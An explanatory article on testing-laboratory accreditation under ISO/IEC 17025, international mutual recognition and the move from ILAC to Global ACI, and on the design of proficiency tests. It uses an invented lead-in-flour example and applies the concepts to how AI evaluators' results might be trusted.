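# Accreditation of testing laboratories and interlaboratory proficiency testing, and their use for AI evaluators

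## What a testing laboratory has to show, and to whom

Laboratory accreditation is a formal finding, by an authoritative body, that a laboratory is competent to do specified tests or calibrations. In interlaboratory proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same or similar items to several laboratories and judges each one's results against criteria fixed in advance. Both practices exist because most people who act on a test result cannot repeat the test and must trust the laboratory. Organisations that test AI models and report the results to others (AI evaluators) ask their readers for the same kind of trust, and the same practices might help them earn it.

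### Two results for one bag of flour

Suppose an importer has a shipment of rice flour, and the legal limit for lead is 100 micrograms per kilogram (all numbers in this example are invented). Laboratory A tests a sample and reports 94, while Laboratory B tests flour from the same bag and reports 108. The importer has no means of testing the flour and must decide whether to release or reject it based on two conflicting reports.

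Before blaming either laboratory, people should check that both measured the same thing. The measurand is the exact quantity that a laboratory sets out to measure, including the conditions that define it. "Lead in the flour" is not specific enough, because it doesn't say whether the flour is dried first. Suppose A weighed the flour as it came out of the bag, B dried it first, and the flour was 12% water. Then A's 94 corresponds to 94/0.88, or about 107, per kilogram of dry flour, so the two results almost agree and neither laboratory made a mistake. The remaining question is whether the legal limit applies to flour as sold or to dry flour.

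Suppose that both weighed it as sold. Laboratory A runs the sample five times in one afternoon, with one analyst and one instrument, and gets 93, 95, 94, 92 and 96. That spread, a standard deviation of about 1.6, is A's repeatability. B does the same and gets an equally tight cluster around 108. Each laboratory has good reason to feel confident from its own results alone, but the two clusters are about 14 apart.

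Reproducibility is the spread in results when different laboratories test the same item by the same method. Suppose eight laboratories, including A and B, report 94, 108, 99, 91, 103, 112, 97 and 96. The standard deviation is about 7, more than four times the repeatability. If the spread is roughly normal, two results from such laboratories will be within about 20 of each other 95% of the time (1.96 × √2 × 7). A gap of 14 is therefore ordinary for this method. The importer needed the reproducibility figure from the start, and neither laboratory could have calculated it alone.

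Bias is the systematic part of the error, the amount by which the average of a laboratory's repeated results differs from the true value. Repeating the test doesn't reveal bias, but A can look for it by testing a reference material, in this case a flour whose lead content another body has already established. If the reference flour contains 50 and A keeps finding 47, A's results are 6% low, perhaps because its acid leaves some of the lead undissolved. Correcting the original result of 94 for this bias gives 100, which is exactly the limit.

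A useful report therefore gives a range as well as a figure. Measurement uncertainty is a stated range or standard deviation describing how far the true value may plausibly lie from the result, and it ought to cover doubt about bias as well as scatter. With an uncertainty of 12 either way, A's original result runs from 82 to 106 and B's from 96 to 120. The limit falls inside both ranges, so neither laboratory has shown whether the flour is above or below it. Whether A may still write "pass" depends on its decision rule, a term from the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), for the rule on how to account for uncertainty when stating that an item conforms. A's result of 94 passes if the rule compares only the figure with the limit, but not if the whole range must lie below the limit.

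The last term is traceability. BIPM (2026), the international bureau that maintains the SI units, describes it as the link from measurements at the workplace to the SI or other internationally accepted references. Laboratory A calibrates its instrument with a lead solution. The maker of the solution weighed the lead on a balance, and a technician calibrated the balance with masses that a national metrology institute had compared with its own standards. Chains like this make a microgram at A the same as a microgram at B. They don't correct for lead left in the residue at the bottom of A's flask.

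### Who checks the laboratory

The importer cannot inspect either laboratory, so an accreditation body such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or NATA in Australia does it. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation Process* (2026) describes how one such body works. The council recruits specialists from government, universities and industry, who visit the laboratory and interview its key technical staff. They also have the laboratory demonstrate its tests, work on samples that the council supplies or join an interlaboratory comparison. A laboratory that satisfies them gets a certificate and a schedule of the specific tests covered, which is called the scope of accreditation. The certificate is valid for four years, with a surveillance visit roughly every twelve months. The council says accreditation "is not a blanket approval" for everything the laboratory does, so accreditation to test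 for lead in drinking water does not extend to testing for lead in flour.

Accreditation bodies in different countries check one another by peer evaluation. According to ILAC, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, those that pass sign regional and international mutual recognition arrangements, under which each accepts the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own. ILAC managed the worldwide arrangement for laboratories until the end of 2025. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) took over from ILAC and from the parallel forum for certification bodies on 1 January 2026, according to its letter to regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). The letter offers regulators a model clause under which they accept results only from bodies that a signatory has accredited "for the relevant standard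 and scope", so accreditation for other work is not enough.

Suppose both laboratories are accredited to test flour for lead. The importer then knows that A and B are each competent to do the test, but still does not know whether the flour is legal.

Accreditation differs from certification, which is a third party's statement that a product, process, person or management system meets stated requirements. A certificate for the flour would cover only the flour. A certificate that B's management system meets ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, would cover how B runs its affairs, and B could earn it without any assessor watching it measure lead. Accreditation does give some assurance about management, because ISO/IEC 17025 states that laboratories conforming to it will also operate generally in accordance with the principles of ISO 9001. Customers still suspected that accredited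 laboratories had no recognised quality system, so ISO and the two international accreditation organisations signed a joint statement in June 2005 to correct this. They revised it in 2009 and 2017, as NIST's *Joint ISO-ILAC-IAF Communique on 17025* records.

### From national schemes to an international standard

Australia's National Association of Testing Authorities (NATA, 2022) dates its council's first meeting to February 1947 and calls its national system for accrediting laboratories the world's first. Other countries were slow to follow. *ILAC celebrates 30 Years*, a release from the Irish accreditation board (INAB), lists five schemes with practical experience by 1977: Australia's, New Zealand's (1973), one at the US Department of Commerce (1976), and two that had started that year, in Britain and Denmark.

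The first international conference on laboratory accreditation took place in Copenhagen on 24–28 October 1977. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), Danish and US officials arranged the meeting to discuss the paperwork behind Danish food exports to America, and informally invited other governments. INAB and IISD both put the attendance at about twenty countries. The US Department of Commerce's *Summary of Proceedings* (1978), from the follow-up conference in Washington, gives seventeen nations and three international organisations, and someone may later have added the two figures together to get twenty.

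The Washington delegates had three options. They could publish a directory of accrediting organisations without checking each one's description of itself, form a group to verify those descriptions and compare practice, or build a full system with common criteria, surveillance and mutual recognition. The task force recommended the second, saying it would produce a sounder and more useful directory than the first and keep up the momentum from the Copenhagen meeting. It noted that the agreement for a full system would take a long time to negotiate, cost much more and raise more legal problems. Per Lund Thoft, who had chaired the Copenhagen meeting, thought formal reciprocal recognition was a long way off. It came twenty-two years later, in 2000, when, according to ILAC's own history, 36 accreditation bodies from 28 economies signed its mutual recognition arrangement.

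The written criteria came much sooner. Another task force, led by an ISO delegate, argued that any recognition across borders needed a common document for judging laboratories' technical competence. It drafted one, which ISO published in 1978 as Guide 25. NATA traces the guide to its own early publication *Requirements for Registration*. The two accounts can both be true if the drafters worked from the Australian text.

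In 1999, ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, replaced the guide with a full standard, ISO/IEC 17025. By the time they revised it in 2005, accreditation bodies had used it to approve some 25,000 laboratories, according to an ISO release carried by Times Higher Education, *New edition of influential ISO/IEC standard on competence of laboratories* (2005). The third edition, published in November 2017, replaced some detailed prescriptions with performance requirements, gave laboratories more freedom over procedures and paperwork, and defined the word "laboratory" for the first time. British laboratories had three years to move to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 published*.

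The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025 still appears to be current. Its catalogue entry has the status "confirmed", which ISO assigns when a periodic review keeps a standard in force. ILAC's *Secretariat Update* (2025) listed the ISO working groups in which ILAC took part that May. Two were revising other standards and none was revising ISO/IEC 17025, though this is only weak evidence about what the committee may have started since. *ISO 17025:2025 Transition* (Holland, 2026), a post on a vendor's site, announced that ISO had published a "third edition" in September 2025 and that laboratories must conform to it by September 2028. But no catalogue entry supports this, and the title page of the 2017 text already reads "Third edition", so laboratories should not plan around the post.

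### An AI evaluation as a test

In 2017, ISO added a broad definition of a laboratory as a body that performs testing, calibration, or sampling for either. The definition does not require the equipment of a chemistry laboratory, and the standard applies to organisations with any number of staff.

An AI evaluation easily fits this description. The item under test is a particular version of a model, with its safeguards on or off. The procedure has four parts. The first is a set of tasks, for example a hundred programs with security flaws to find. The second is the evaluation harness, the software that gives the tasks to the model, sets its tools and limits, and collects its answers. The third is elicitation, the evaluator's effort to bring out what the model can do through prompts, tools and settings. The fourth is scoring, by a fixed check, by human experts or by a judge model, which is a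 language model that marks another model's answers. The result is either a score (60 tasks solved out of 100) or a finding (the model could not complete an attack without human help).

Most of the terms from the flour example also apply to AI evaluation. "Skill at finding security flaws" is as poorly defined as "lead in the flour" until someone specifies the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the budget for each task. Two evaluators who specify these differently have different measurands. Repeatability matters because language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run of the same tasks can give a different score. Reproducibility covers whatever changes when another evaluator does the work. Weak elicitation causes a downward bias, as undissolved lead does, because the procedure misses an ability the model has. A lenient judge model biases the score upwards.

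The usual standard error can understate the uncertainty in an evaluation result. If a model succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, the formula √(0.6 × 0.4/100) gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and so a range of roughly 50% to 70%. That range accounts for chance in which tasks were selected, but not for the possibility that a more patient evaluator would have got 75 successes from the same model on the same tasks.

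Traceability is the requirement that applies least well to AI evaluation. There is no SI unit of hacking skill, and no counterpart to the reference flour, which would be a model whose true score a higher authority has established. Two evaluators can agree to use one fixed version of a task set as a common standard, but that standard rests only on their agreement.

The reader of an AI evaluation is usually in the importer's position or a worse one. The importer could at least pay a third laboratory to repeat the test, but the reader of an AI evaluation may have no way to get it repeated. The model may be unreleased, or the evaluator may have tested a version without safeguards that the developer will not give to anyone else. Evaluators often keep their tasks private, because published tasks can leak into the training data of later models and spoil the test. Long runs take a lot of computing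 and expert time, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time the report appears. Working to ISO/IEC 17025 would not make everything public either. The standard requires a laboratory to keep what it learns in its work confidential unless the customer, who is the developer if the developer commissioned the test, agrees to release it or has already made it public, or the law requires its release.

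That leaves evidence about whoever ran the test. No one kind of it will do alone. IUPAC's *proficiency testing*, an entry in the international chemistry union's compendium of terms, carries a note that taking part in proficiency tests does not replace a laboratory's internal quality control, or the reverse. The main kinds, with the question that each can answer, are these:

- Assessment against ISO/IEC 17025: do experts who examine the laboratory's staff, methods, equipment and records find it able to do this particular test?
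- Mutual recognition: do other accreditation bodies, having examined the one that accredited the laboratory, accept its judgement as equal to their own?
- Proficiency tests: how close does the laboratory come to the value that the organiser treats as correct?
- Collaborative studies: when competent laboratories all follow one written method, how far apart are their results?
- Blind tests: does the laboratory do as well on an item that it takes for routine work?
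- The laboratory's record in the field: how often have wrong results gone out to customers, and how did anyone find out?

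## Evidence from assessment: ISO/IEC 17025 and mutual recognition

Assessors judge a laboratory against the requirements in clauses 4 to 8 of ISO/IEC 17025:2017. The requirements apply to laboratories of every kind, so they don't specify details such as oven temperatures or pass marks. Each laboratory has to work out what the requirements mean for its own tests, and the assessor has to judge whether it did so sensibly.

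### What the standard requires

Clause 4 covers impartiality and confidentiality. A laboratory must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its work. It must continually look for risks to its impartiality from its ownership, contracts, funding and staff relationships, and show how it removes or reduces any it finds. A manufacturer may still run its own laboratory, and a customer may pay for the test, since otherwise hardly any commercial laboratory could conform. An accredited laboratory may therefore have serious conflicts of interest if it has identified them and can show an assessor what it does about them. The laboratory must also make legally enforceable commitments to confidentiality and tell the customer beforehand what it intends to publish.

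Clause 5 requires the laboratory to be a legal entity, or a defined part of one, so that somebody is answerable for its work. The laboratory must write down the range of activities for which it claims to conform, and that range can't include work that it permanently contracts out.

Clause 6 covers resources. For every job that can affect a result, the laboratory sets out the education, skill and experience required, checks that the person doing it has them, authorises that person for particular tasks and keeps monitoring their work. Equipment includes software and reference materials as well as instruments. If a balance proves faulty, the laboratory must take it out of use and work out which earlier results it may have affected.

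The same clause requires traceability, normally through an unbroken chain of calibrations to the SI. Some quantities have no such chain, such as the octane number of petrol, which is defined only by comparing the fuel with reference mixtures in a specified engine. For these cases the standard accepts other references, including specified methods and consensus standards, if they are clearly described, accepted as fit for the purpose, and supported by suitable comparisons. An AI evaluator that wanted to conform would have to rely on this provision.

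Clause 7, the longest, covers a job from the customer's request to the report. Clause 8 covers the management system: control of documents and records, corrective action, internal audits and management reviews. A laboratory can meet clause 8 directly or by running a system that conforms to ISO 9001. If it takes the second route, it must still meet all of clauses 4 to 7, which contain nearly all the technical requirements.

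### Methods, uncertainty and checks on results

If a customer asks Laboratory A, from the flour example, to measure "lead in rice flour" without naming a method, clause 7.2 requires A to choose a suitable one and tell the customer which it chose. The standard recommends methods from standards bodies, reputable technical organisations, scientific journals or equipment makers, but A may use its own.

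The evidence A must then provide depends on where the method came from. If A uses a published standard method as written, it has to verify the method, which means showing that A can achieve the required performance on its own premises. It might test the reference flour ten times and check the average and the spread against the figures published with the method. If A developed the method itself, altered a standard one or applies it to a material outside its intended range, A has to validate it, which means showing that the method is fit for that use.

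The standard lists several validation techniques, which detect different faults. Testing a reference material can reveal bias. Changing one condition at a time, such as raising or lowering the acid temperature by five degrees, shows whether small departures from the procedure affect the result. Comparing results with those from a second, already validated method can reveal interference from a substance that is in the customer's flour but not in the reference flour. Comparing results with other laboratories can show whether people outside A get the same answer from the same written procedure.

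A doesn't have to do all of this, only as much validation as the application needs. The assessor's expertise matters most here, because an assessor who has never dissolved flour in acid can't tell whether A tried the right variations. A's demonstrated performance must also be relevant to the customer's needs. A method that can't reliably quantify anything below 150 micrograms per kilogram may be good enough for contaminated soil, but it is useless for checking a legal limit of 100.

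Clause 7.6 requires a laboratory to identify everything that contributes significantly to the uncertainty of its results. The flour example gave A an uncertainty of 12 either way without explaining it. With invented numbers, the calculation might run as follows:

| Source of doubt in A's result | Standard deviation (micrograms per kilogram) |
|---|---|
| Scatter between repeat runs | 1.6 |
| Lead that the acid leaves undissolved | 5.0 |
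| Strength of the calibration solution | 0.9 |
| Differences between parts of the bag | 2.5 |

If the four sources are independent, their squares add, and the combined uncertainty is √(1.6² + 5.0² + 0.9² + 2.5²) ≈ 5.9. Laboratories usually double this figure, here to ±12, to get a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The undissolved lead accounts for 72% of the total variance. Averaging five runs instead of reporting one would narrow the range only to about ±11.4. If A instead used the reference flour to measure and correct for the lead it loses, bringing the 5.0 down to 1.5, the range would shrink to about ±7.

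A's uncorrected result was 94, against a limit of 100. If the errors are roughly normal and nothing else is known about the flour, the standard deviation of 5.9 leaves about a 15% chance that the true value is above the limit. A decision rule that passes any result under 100 accepts that risk. To keep the risk below 5%, A could pass only results under about 90. The standard prescribes neither rule, but the laboratory must document the one it uses, taking into account the risks of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, and agree it with the customer unless the specification already contains one.

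ISO/IEC 17025 allows a testing laboratory to estimate measurement uncertainty from theory or from experience with the method when the nature of the test rules out a rigorous calculation. The laboratory must include the uncertainty in the test report only if it matters to the validity or use of the result, the customer asks for it, or it affects whether the item conforms to a limit. Many test reports from accredited laboratories therefore give a single number with no range.

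Clause 7.7 is about catching errors after the method is in use. A might keep a large jar of its own flour and test a portion with every batch. Suppose that after thirty batches the results average 80, with a standard deviation of 2. Chance alone would put a result outside 74 to 86 only about three times in a thousand, so such a result is good reason to stop the batch. A long run of results slightly above 80 suggests that the measurements are drifting. The clause lists other checks, including retesting old samples and giving analysts samples whose content they don't know.

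None of these checks would reveal an error that A has made from the beginning, because A's results on the jar are compared only with its own earlier results. The clause therefore also requires the laboratory to compare its results with those of other laboratories, through proficiency tests or other interlaboratory comparisons, where these are available and appropriate. A laboratory can therefore conform without any outside comparison if no other laboratory performs its test.

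### One accreditation from application to renewal

The Singapore Accreditation Council's procedure shows how assessors apply all this. Suppose Laboratory A in Singapore wants accreditation to test for lead in rice flour. Its management system must have been running for at least two months before the assessment. The laboratory applies online and sends documents about its staff, equipment, calibrations and practices. It may ask for a preliminary assessment, in which the council points out what still needs fixing.

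The council then appoints a team, with a leader and one or more technical assessors or experts. The team works from ISO/IEC 17025 and the council's technical notes for the field. The council has notes for chemical and biological laboratories, civil engineering, gaming and information technology, so it already applies the standard to software tests.

The assessors interview the technical staff, arrange a practical check, and question anyone A has nominated to sign accredited reports. A nominee with a diploma in the subject needs three years of related experience, while one who left education at A level or earlier needs eight. Every nominee takes an online quiz before the visit, and the council approves nobody without an interview. The approval applies only to work at that laboratory.

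When the laboratory fails to meet a requirement, the assessors record a nonconformity in one of three grades. A minor nonconformity has no serious adverse effect on the results. A significant one has a serious adverse effect or breaks the council's terms. A critical one threatens the credibility of the whole scheme, and the council's examples include a totally invalid method, a lack of competent staff for key work and a complete breakdown of records. In A's case, an unsigned training record would probably be minor, a balance long overdue for calibration might be significant, and having nobody who understands the instrument would be critical. A minor nonconformity that persists without a plausible explanation may become significant.

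An applicant with a critical nonconformity doesn't get accreditation for the test concerned, though it may ask for another assessment once it has fixed the problem. For nonconformities of other grades, the applicant has a month to submit its corrective action, with a root cause analysis and evidence of the repair. The assessors review this online and return to the laboratory only if they think it necessary. If the applicant disputes a finding at the closing meeting, the council may bring in other technical experts before it decides.

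The assessors send their report to a review committee made up of members of the relevant technical committee and of the council's committee for laboratories, and the committee for laboratories decides whether to grant accreditation. Once A has its four-year certificate, a critical nonconformity at one of the yearly visits can lead the council to suspend or withdraw part of its scope. A then has one week to produce a plan and a month from the last day of the visit to carry it out. A laboratory can also temporarily lose its accredited status without doing anything wrong, for instance by moving to new premises or losing all its approved signatories, and the council may need to visit again before reinstating it.

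### Fixed and flexible scopes

A fixed scope lists each test separately. A's entry might read "lead in rice flour, 10 to 500 micrograms per kilogram, by mass spectrometry", followed by the method number. If a customer asks for cadmium in oat flour, A may do the work but can't report it as accredited. To add the test in Singapore, A has to request an extension at least a month before its next surveillance or renewal visit, unless the council arranges a separate visit.

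A flexible scope lets the laboratory make changes within set boundaries. If A's entry read "toxic metals in cereal products by mass spectrometry", A could add cadmium in oat flour as soon as it had validated the method. The accreditation body has in effect judged A's ability to validate new tests, and at later visits it looks at how A handled the ones it added. A has to keep an up-to-date list of what it offers under the scope.

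A flexible scope gives the customer less assurance. With a fixed scope, an outside expert has at least considered the test by name, whereas with a flexible one, A may have issued results from a new test for months before any assessor looks at it. Fields where methods change every few months, such as AI evaluation, could hardly manage with fixed scopes alone, so people reading results in those fields would depend more heavily on the laboratory's own validation.

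### Who assesses the accreditation bodies

Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, last revised in 2017. It bars them from selling the services they accredit and from working as consultants to the laboratories they judge. The people who carry out an assessment may not decide on the accreditation, which is why Singapore has a review committee. An accreditation cycle may last at most five years, with no more than two years between visits, so the Singapore council does more than the minimum.

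Peer evaluators work from this standard. *The accreditation network*, a page from Switzerland's State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO), describes teams of international experts who examine each member body's competence, independence and compliance with standards. Most of these experts work for other accreditation bodies. They read the member body's procedures and a sample of its files, and observe its assessors at work in laboratories. A full evaluation normally takes place about every four years.

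Regional groups organise most of this, and the global organisation evaluates the groups. APAC, the group for Asia and the Pacific, traces its arrangement to agreements of 1997 and 1998, and most of its signatories are also recognised under the global one. European Accreditation (EA), the European group, had 47 members in January 2026, 44 of which had signed its agreement (*EA Report to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated and Regions January 2026*, 2026). It had 48 members until November 2025, when it ended the membership of San Marino's accreditation body, which was already suspended, because that body no longer met the membership requirements.

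Recognition covers only the activities that the peers have evaluated, which each signatory's sheet lists with dates. Global ACI's *Annex A* (2026) for the Czech Republic lists testing and calibration from 2 November 2000, inspection from 2012, proficiency testing providers from 2019 and reference material producers from 2020. Global ACI's *Annex A* for the Bureau of Laboratory Accreditation in Thailand lists testing, proficiency testing providers and reference material producers, but not calibration. The arrangement therefore gives a foreign buyer a reason to accept test reports from laboratories that this bureau accredited, but not calibration certificates.

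Peer evaluation has an obvious weakness because the evaluators belong to the group they evaluate. An accreditation body that judges another harshly this year may later be evaluated by the other's staff. But every member suffers if a lax one devalues the shared mark, and few people outside accreditation bodies know enough about the work to judge it. Global ACI's leaders face similar incentives. Its first chair comes from the accreditation centre of the Gulf states and its vice chair from Italy's accreditation body, according to ILAC's *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

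### From ILAC to Global ACI

The global arrangement for laboratories grew a great deal before ILAC handed it over. ILAC's *Update from the Secretariat* lists 121 signatories representing 122 economies as of 15 October 2025, and more than 114,600 laboratories accredited by those signatories. The numbers of signatories and economies differ because some signatories represent several economies and some economies have several signatories.

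ILAC and its counterpart for certification bodies, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), agreed in 2019 to create a single organisation. Their members endorsed the new body in Berlin in October 2024, and its founders registered it in New Zealand that December. According to European Accreditation, it now runs one arrangement with eleven scopes, covering testing, calibration, management system certification and other activities.

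Little changed for laboratories on 1 January 2026. Existing accreditations kept their recognition, and Global ACI told regulators that they could leave references to ILAC in their rules until they were able to amend them. Global ACI expects the old ILAC and IAF marks to remain in use until 1 January 2029 or later. A new mark exists, but NATA's *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* reports that Global ACI has postponed introducing it until the trademark is registered across the member economies.

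Transferring the members took longer. According to ILAC's history of the merger, 103 accreditation bodies had joined Global ACI as full members by October 2025. That number isn't directly comparable with ILAC's 121, because it can include bodies that accredit only certifiers. In April 2026 Global ACI still said only that a majority of the former members had transferred. UKAS says the new organisation reaches 142 countries, but that figure includes stakeholders as well as accreditation bodies.

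Germany was the most conspicuous absentee. Its advisory board on accreditation at first recommended against joining, for legal and practical reasons, according to *There is new hope for an agreement on GLOBAC*, a statement from the German accreditation body, DAkkS. (GLOBAC was an earlier short name for Global ACI.) When the European group voted in September 2025 to apply, European Accreditation recorded two requests from its members. They wanted the words "engage in trade" removed from the new body's constitution and an assurance that no member would have to follow rules that conflicted with national or regional law. Lawyers for the two sides agreed on amendments that November, which apparently averted a split in the world's accreditation system, according to DAkkS's *Possible agreement between GLOBAC and 41 WTO Member States*. DAkkS still attended the April 2026 meetings in Prague only as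 an observer. Global ACI (2026) announced on 23 September that DAkkS had become a full member and a signatory for testing, calibration and several other activities.

The dispute shows how much the arrangement depends on outside law. DAkkS (2026) says that declarations of conformity gain mutual recognition only where a state's law, or a contract in a voluntary scheme, refers to the arrangement. This is more cautious than UKAS's summary of the idea, "Accredited once, accepted everywhere". The US Consumer Product Safety Commission provides such a reference by accepting third-party tests of children's products only from laboratories that a signatory of the ILAC arrangement has accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 and whose scope includes the test in question. Where no law or contract refers to the arrangement, a regulator may ignore a foreign accreditation, even if the peer evaluation went well.

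### One accreditation body or several

EU law requires mutual recognition. Under Regulation 765/2008, which has applied since 2010, each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which must operate on a non-profit basis and exercises public authority. A state that doesn't find it worthwhile to have its own body may use another state's. National authorities must accept accreditations from any of these bodies that has passed peer evaluation.

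A laboratory normally has to apply in the country where it is established. It may apply abroad only if its own country has no accreditation body and no arrangement to use another country's, or if the national body doesn't offer accreditation for the activity or hasn't passed peer evaluation for it. *International accreditation*, from the Finnish accreditation service FINAS, says that even then the two bodies always discuss and agree on the work. According to the regulation's preamble, these limits exist because competition between accreditation bodies would turn accreditation into a commercial service, which doesn't fit its role as the last level of control over those who test and certify.

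The United States has taken the opposite course. The Department of Commerce's 1976 scheme continues as the National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program at NIST, but laboratories can also go to private bodies such as A2LA or ANAB, which have signed the same global arrangement. ANAB's *International Recognition* lists testing, calibration and inspection among the activities for which ANAB is recognized. An American laboratory can therefore compare fees and waiting times, and leave an accreditation body that it finds unreasonable.

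A laboratory can also leave an accreditation body that it finds too strict, which is the main worry about competition between these bodies. An accreditation body depends on fees from the laboratories it assesses, and if it withdraws a test from a client's scope, the client may move to a competitor. Peer evaluation is supposed to enforce a minimum level of strictness, but a visit about every four years that covers a sample of files probably can't detect modest differences. European bodies charge fees too, but their clients can't switch to a competitor.

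That brings its own problems, for example in Germany. A broad alliance of business, farming and laboratory associations finds structural defects at DAkkS and wants extensive reform, according to *Reformierung der Deutschen Akkreditierungstelle (DAkkS)* (2026), an entry by the trade association Grofor in the German parliament's lobby register. Its demands include an end to DAkkS's own national interpretations of the rules and protection for small firms against higher fees, according to *Alliance of associations calls for more business friendly accreditation*, from the German plastics institute SKZ. Medical societies, including the German society for hygiene and microbiology (DGHM, 2026), signed a separate letter about reforming the procedure.

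These complaints come from organisations that pay for accreditation or represent those that do, and they concern cost and procedure. They aren't evidence about whether German laboratories get more or fewer wrong answers than American ones. But if DAkkS does apply the same standards more strictly than its neighbours, as the complaint about national interpretations implies, peer evaluators have been treating unequal accreditations as equal, and a reader who sees the common mark can't tell them apart.

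### What assessors can and cannot see

When accreditation works, it gives good evidence that a laboratory has the people, equipment and methods to do the tests it is accredited for properly. An outside expert has questioned the analysts, read the validation records and perhaps watched the work, which reveals much more than a customer could find out alone.

An assessment is weak evidence about any particular result. Suppose assessors watch ten tests at a laboratory that gets one result in a hundred wrong. About 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), they will see no errors. If the laboratory gets one in twenty wrong, they will still see none about 60% of the time. Watching can expose an analyst who doesn't know how to do the test, but it is a poor way to find one who makes a mistake every few weeks. The assessors have to infer the rate of such mistakes from the laboratory's own control charts and its record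 in comparisons with other laboratories.

Assessors also don't decide whether the customer ordered the right test. Rice contains several chemical forms of arsenic, and the inorganic forms are far more toxic than the organic ones that are common in food. A laboratory may be accredited to measure total arsenic in rice, measure it accurately and report the uncertainty correctly, but the buyer still can't tell from the total how much of the arsenic is inorganic. The standard does require the laboratory to check that its method meets the customer's requirements. But if the customer asked only for total arsenic, the method meets them, and an assessor would have no reason to object.

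A more familiar complaint from laboratory staff is that accreditation rewards paperwork. Under Singapore's procedure, for example, a laboratory applies by submitting documents and shows that it has corrected its faults in the same way, unless the assessors choose to return. A laboratory can calibrate its balance on schedule, file every training record and still report too little lead because 6% of it stayed in the flask.

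Accreditation bodies can fairly reply that their technical assessors come from the field, question staff and can ask to see the test done. Without the records, nobody could repeat a disputed test under the original conditions or find the results that a faulty instrument had spoiled. The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025 also partly addressed the criticism by dropping the requirements for a quality manual and a quality manager. The Singapore council grades nonconformities largely by their effect on the results, although it still treats a total breakdown of records as critical, as it does a totally invalid method.

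How well the reply works depends on how much of a visit the assessors spend at the bench, which published procedures don't specify. Singapore's procedure leaves the choice of practical checks to the assessment team. For the rest of the year, the assessors have only records the laboratory writes itself. The council also reserves unannounced assessments for special reasons such as a complaint, so analysts normally know when its assessors are coming.

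## Evidence from proficiency tests: how they are designed and scored

An assessor can read a laboratory's records and watch it work, but usually doesn't know the right answers to the customers' tests. The organiser of a proficiency test sends laboratories an item whose value it knows or can work out, and marks their results against that value. Participants measure the items unsupervised, according to IUPAC's definition, so the score reflects the whole laboratory's work, including how its staff log samples, do calculations and type up reports. In medicine, some organisers call their schemes external quality assessment (EQA).

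Accreditation bodies assess the competence of proficiency test organisers against ISO/IEC 17043, last revised in 2023. ISO 13528 covers the statistics. Its third edition (ISO, 2022) is a minor revision of the 2015 text, whose draft (ISO, 2013) contained most of the same methods. ISO (2026) added a three-page amendment, and ISO received a proposal for another revision on 22 June 2026.

### From the flour to the results

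Suppose an organiser wants to test how well eight laboratories measure lead in rice flour (the numbers are again invented). It first decides how much spread it would accept in the results of competent laboratories. ISO 13528 calls this figure the standard deviation for proficiency assessment, written σpt, and most of the later checks depend on it. In this example, the organiser chooses 10 micrograms per kilogram.

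The organiser then mixes a batch of flour and fills the packets. If the packets differ, a laboratory may get a bad score because of the packet it received. To check for this, ISO's draft has the organiser pick at least ten finished packets at random, take two portions from each and measure all the portions in random order by one method. Even identical packets would give slightly different averages, because no method repeats perfectly, so the organiser subtracts that scatter. If the packet averages have a standard deviation of 2.0, and portions from the same packet have one of 1.6, the packets themselves differ by √(2.0² − 1.6²/2) ≈ 1.6. (Averaging two portions halves the variance, hence the 2.)

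The batch is good enough if this figure is no more than 0.3σpt, which is 3 here. A batch at the limit would widen the spread of the laboratories' results by only about 4%, since √(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04. If the batch fails, the organiser can mix a new one or adjust the scoring to allow for the differences between packets. When packets are very alike, the formula can require the square root of a negative number, a fault that ISO corrected in the 2022 edition.

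The flour must also stay the same until the last laboratory has tested it. Lead doesn't decay, but flour that absorbs 3% of its weight in water in transit will contain about 3% less lead per kilogram. The organiser therefore keeps some packets, ideally ones that have been through the post, and measures at least three of them in duplicate after the round ends. Their average should be within 0.3σpt of the average measured before the round.

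In calibration, participants often take turns with a single instrument, so there are no packets to compare, but the instrument must stay stable throughout the round. INTA, Spain's institute of aerospace technology, has a 2026 round of this kind for temperature simulation, in which participants share a calibrator worth about €10,000.

Organisers send the packets with instructions on storage, units and the deadline. *Behind the scenes of EQA*, a preprint about medical schemes by Buchta, Marrington and colleagues, explains that laboratories should handle the item as if it came from a patient and give it to the staff who do the routine work. This is hard to do fully because many laboratories send patients' results out electronically but still enter results for the organiser by hand. A typing error in a round may therefore be unrelated to the accuracy of the reports that doctors receive. Some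 organisers now connect directly to the laboratory's computer system to avoid this problem. Organisers can't accept results that arrive after they have published the assigned value, the value they treat as correct.

Someone experienced with such data reviews the results before any calculations are done. According to ISO's draft, wrong units and swapped items turn up in most rounds, and the organiser leaves these blunders out of the statistics. Results that form two separate clusters are more worrying. Half the laboratories may have dried the flour and half not, for example, and the organiser has to resolve this before scoring anyone.

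### Where the assigned value comes from

The organiser can determine the value from how it made the item. It adds a weighed amount of lead to flour that contains practically none, then calculates the concentration. This is called formulation, and its uncertainty comes mainly from the weighing and the purity of the lead. However, added lead often dissolves more readily than lead that the rice plant took up. An acid that leaves 6% of the natural lead undissolved might dissolve all of the added lead, and the round would not reveal the laboratory's bias.

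Using a certified reference material avoids the calculation, because its certificate gives a value and an uncertainty. But buying a unit for every participant can be expensive, and a laboratory may recognise the material and look up the certified value. Manufacturers also process these materials heavily to make them last, so they may not behave like ordinary flour. A cheaper option is to have one competent laboratory measure the organiser's own batch alongside a certified material.

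Otherwise, the organiser can average the results of a few expert laboratories. ISO's draft gives the uncertainty of that average as (1.25/p) × √(sum of the squared standard uncertainties), where p is the number of experts. If four experts each claim an uncertainty of 3, the result is 1.25/4 × √36 ≈ 1.9. This figure is reliable only if the claimed uncertainties are accurate, and the experts may share a bias. If their results differ by more than the claimed uncertainties allow, the organiser should increase the uncertainty of the average.

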